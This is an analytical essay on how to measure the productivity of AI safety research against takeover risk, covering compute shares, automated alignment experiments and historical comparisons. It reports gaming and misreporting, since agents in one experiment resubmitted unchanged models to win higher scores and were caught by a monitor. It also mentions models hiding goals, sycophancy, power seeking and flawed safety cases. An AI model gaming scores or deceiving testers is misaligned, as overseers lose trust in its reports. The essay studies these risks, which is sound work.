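Nobody can test whether safety research prevents an AI takeover the way doctors test a treatment, by counting deaths with and without it, because a takeover hasn't happened and could happen only once. Suppose the catastrophe rate is either 0.0047 a month, the starting rate at full speed in Gan's scenario, or half that because safety research has worked. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 94.5 percent at the higher rate and 97.2 percent at the lower. After such a year, someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should put only about 51 percent on the lower one.

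Assessors could estimate the risk before and after a piece of research, rather than waiting for catastrophes. Gan writes that regulators would need to measure, among other things, the rate at which particular safety work lowers assessed hazard. But good research can raise the estimate. If assessors put a model's risk at 1 percent a month and then learn from a new audit that the model hides its goals, they might raise their estimate to 3 percent. The audit's measured productivity would then be negative even though the audit was useful.

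It is also hard to decide which work to count, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability research for a rule that would limit it. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work perfectly, and choose to count doubtful work as capability research, since companies would have reason to relabel capability research as safety research. That choice is sensible for a limit on capabilities, but anyone who used the same categories to measure safety effort would undercount it, which would make safety research look more productive than it is.

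### How much effort goes in

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the best public figure for the share of AI research compute that goes to safety. Alignment, interpretability, evaluation and other safety work took 6 percent at Anthropic in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The share was 12 percent for research that AI agents helped carry out. Anthropic calls both figures conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Gan points out that the 6 percent relies on best-effort labels.

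These are shares of research compute, whereas Gan's model uses safety's share of all compute. In the scenario, safety gets 5 percent of all compute, which is 9 percent of research compute. If Anthropic divided its compute between research and customers as the scenario does, 6 percent of research compute would be 3.3 percent of the total. By Gan's formula, the company would learn 9 percent more slowly than the scenario assumes. If safety's true share of research compute were 12 percent, the company would learn 7 percent faster than the scenario assumes. Doubling the share from 6 to 12 percent therefore speeds up learning by less than a fifth, but only because Gan assumes that half of learning needs no compute and that the other half has strongly diminishing returns to compute.

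One week's figure can't show how much safety effort has accumulated. But if safety's share of compute had stayed constant while total compute doubled every six months, three quarters of all the safety compute ever used would have been used in the past year, so poor records from earlier years would hardly matter. They would matter a lot if accumulated effort were measured in researcher-years, because people were doing safety research long before it needed much compute.

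Researcher-years have a different problem, which is that the unit changes as AI does more of the work. By August 2026, Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human oversight, in 26 percent of Anthropic's measured AI research and development, up from below 1 percent in February. A researcher with that much help may get through several times as much work in a year.

Companies' pledges are a poor guide to how much they put into safety research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team in charge less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. The pledge also covered a fixed amount of compute, which would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. If a company's compute doubles every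 six months, 20 percent of its current stock is 1.25 percent of its stock two years from now. Yoshua Bengio and others called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not set a share.

Publications offer another rough measure. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model judge from the titles whether each of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers was about safety. Safety's share seemed to be falling at Anthropic. Finke says the biggest flaw is that a short announcement counts as much as a year-long study. Companies also choose what to publish, so the data would miss a safety team that keeps its work private.

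Better input data may become available. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide compute between AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. A few years of these reports would supply $I$, which could be summed to give $E$, but they would not measure how much the research improved safety.

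### What happened when AI agents did the research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closest to recording how safety results vary with effort. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of model misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and falling for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful).

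Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, tackled one failure at a time in a small open model. Each agent read the existing literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

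A training method that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60 to 80 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

Scores rose for all ten failures. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety also wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about \$4 an hour in model fees, and a human researcher cost \$150 an hour. If all five agents ran for those 6.4 hours, the fees came to about \$130, compared with up to \$1,200 for one human proposal.

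Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had one attempt and saw no scores, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw each result. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents only had to beat zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

The curve of the best score so far is an unreliable guide to the returns to effort, $p$, because it rises even if nobody learns anything. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the first ten scores would be about 4.6 points too high on average, and the best of all 150 about 8 points too high. The gains in the experiment are real, since the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never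 saw, for all ten failures, but it is much harder to tell how quickly the gains diminish.

An experiment could estimate $p$ more directly by giving the same problem to one agent, five agents and 25 agents for the same number of hours. There is some reason to expect a low value, because extra agents might mostly produce variations of the same methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 percent used one family of techniques. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual methods, scores on the main benchmarks held up or improved. In a separate behavioural audit, the unusual method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

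There are also hints about $q$, the effect of earlier findings on later ones. In tests on sycophancy, removing the literature review reduced the share closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, and removing the forum where agents read each other's results reduced it from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. These drops suggest that past work helps, but each condition was run only once. The starting figures in the two comparisons also differ by about six points, which is as much as the forum seemed to contribute, so chance could plausibly explain some of the drops.

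None of this evidence establishes the productivity of safety research in Gan's sense, because nobody knows how much of the danger comes from these ten failures. If they account for a fifth of the catastrophe rate, halving all ten would lower the total rate by 10 percent. Eliminating them would lower it by 20 percent, and more work of this kind would not lower it further. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, and they name unknown or rare failures as the first way automated alignment could go wrong.

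Research without a reliable score may go much worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could then produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if no agent intends any harm. In the models, the company would overestimate $S$. If it believed it had halved the danger four times but had halved it only twice, the danger would be four times as high as it thought.

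In the experiment, a monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, though these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Does the knowledge carry over?

Early research protects later systems only if its lessons still work on them. Chen and colleagues tested this and found that the best methods worked on the unseen benchmarks and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also did better than no treatment almost everywhere in Petri, an automated audit that uses longer conversations to try to bring out a model's bad behaviour. Methods developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise, so the breadth of the research affected how much of it carried over.

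The recipe carried over, but the researchers had to train the larger model again, which is also how a company would apply an old method to a new system. A 4.7-fold increase in size is small compared with the gap between an AI that automates coding and one that outperforms top experts in nearly everything. These results therefore neither support nor contradict Gan's variant in which half of all knowledge survives that transition. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use heavily to make models more capable.

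A smaller trial came nearer to real conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72 percent. This is an encouraging sign that each AI generation can help align the next. But Sonnet chose methods by their Petri scores, so the best score is probably slightly inflated, and the ten failures are a small part of what the full training has to cover.

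Safety lessons don't always add to one another, because fixing one failure can make another worse, and training a model to behave consistently can entrench its existing bad tendencies. In this trial, the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the other failures. Most models of safety progress treat research as a smooth stock that shrinks only through depreciation, so they can't represent research that reduces safety.

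Speed may not carry over either, because some failures might show up only after an agent has worked on its own for days. Five agents can get through 150 half-hour experiments in a weekend, but they would need 60 days if each experiment took two days. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Choosing what to work on

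Much of a field's productivity depends on people picking the right projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose safety projects well. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that the researchers judged with strong confidence. They estimate that an experienced human would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

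With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model was clearly worse than the humans but only just distinguishable from random guessing. Guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent in about 19 tests out of 20.

Being worse at picking projects could reduce a model's productivity a little or a lot, depending on how many correct choices a project needs. Suppose each pair contained one useful project and one useless one, and the experts' preferences were right. A model that chose correctly 60 percent of the time would need 28 percent more effort than a human at 77 percent to do the same amount of useful work. But if a project needed ten correct choices in a row, the human would succeed 7 percent of the time and the model 0.6 percent, a twelvefold difference.

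The experts' preferences may be wrong. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A more basic limitation is that the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have reduced risk. Experts are expected to agree only 77 percent of the time, even after discussion and after the uncertain cases are dropped, which suggests that they don't know either. Researchers could carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results a few years later, but this would be expensive and would still require some measure of success.

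*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human researchers later studied in four areas of AI, not specifically safety. The AI agents fell well short, though they were better at finding the directions a community was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success.

Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared 30 runs in which their agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they didn't, and the human idea made no difference. The two findings are probably compatible. Judgment matters less when a bad idea can be tested and scored in half an hour. It matters much more for work that takes a year to test, which is common in theoretical alignment research.

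### Comparisons with past projects

Another way to estimate the difficulty of alignment is to compare it with problems that people have already spent a known amount of effort on. One participant in the debate over Chris Olah's scale of difficulty has tried this, mostly with rough figures that AI chatbots produced:

| Problem | Effort in person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 25 years |
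| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 200 years |
| P versus NP so far | 3,000 to 6,000 | 55 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 years |

One participant compared AI safety today with steam safety and rocketry at the points when each had absorbed as much work as AI safety has now, which the participant's middle estimate put at about 10,000 person-years. Steam engineers reached that total in the 1880s, when they were close to done. Rocket engineers reached it around 1950, well before anyone had put a satellite into orbit. AI safety seemed to the participant to be less advanced than steam safety was at that point but more advanced than rocketry, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent done.

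Combined with the range for work so far, this puts $D$, the total amount of work in the fixed-work models, between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years. If cumulative effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the finishing date depends on that rate and the fraction of the work completed, not on the size of $D$. At 20 percent a year, compounded continuously, a field that is 10 percent done needs another 11.5 years, and one that is 20 percent done needs 8. Growth of 40 percent a year halves those times. The participant doubts that the work will be finished in time and wants the field's growth rate to more than double.

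The fraction is also the least certain part of the estimate, because it depends on a sense of how mature the field is, which people can easily get wrong. In 1954, rocket researchers had done less than 1 percent of the work that Apollo would eventually need, and most informed observers would have thought a Moon landing was decades or generations away, but it took 15 years.

The comparisons have other problems. Steam engines and Apollo are on the list because they succeeded, and nobody would think to include a project that consumed a million person-years and failed. P versus NP has absorbed less effort than steam safety did, but few people would call it easier. Steam engineers could also learn from boiler explosions, whereas the first failure of a superintelligent system might leave nobody to learn from it. And if the hard part of alignment is a new idea, as Soares suspects, most of the person-years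 so far may not count towards it.

### Borrowing from capability research

There is much more data on capability research, which could be used to estimate the returns to safety research if the two had similar returns. Their returns are plausibly correlated, because both kinds of researcher study the same models with the same tools, and people move between the two fields. Both kinds of research also go faster when experiments on small models are good guides to large ones and when AI can write reliable code. If the returns are correlated, evidence that capability research has become more productive is also evidence that safety research has.

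The correlation also changes how uncertainty about productivity affects risk. Suppose AI takes four or eight years to become dangerous, depending on how productive research is, and safety takes three or six years. If the two times were independent, with each value equally likely, safety would be ready in time in three cases out of four. If they were perfectly correlated, it would always be ready. But if safety took five or ten years, the chance would be one in four with independence and zero with perfect correlation. A strong correlation therefore makes the outcome depend mainly on which kind of research is faster to begin with, and learning that all research is more productive than expected would not make the outcome look better or worse.

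The strength of the correlation is a matter of judgment. Bloom and colleagues found very different rates of diminishing returns in chips and in crops, so research fields do not all behave alike. Capability researchers also get quick, easy feedback on whether a program runs or a model answers correctly, an advantage that Chen and colleagues expect alignment to lack. The correlation is probably strongest for safety work that has good benchmarks, and much weaker for work on systems that might deceive their testers. Even a perfect correlation would only help to estimate the powers $p$ and $q$, since data on capability research do not measure how much a given advance in safety lowers the catastrophe rate.
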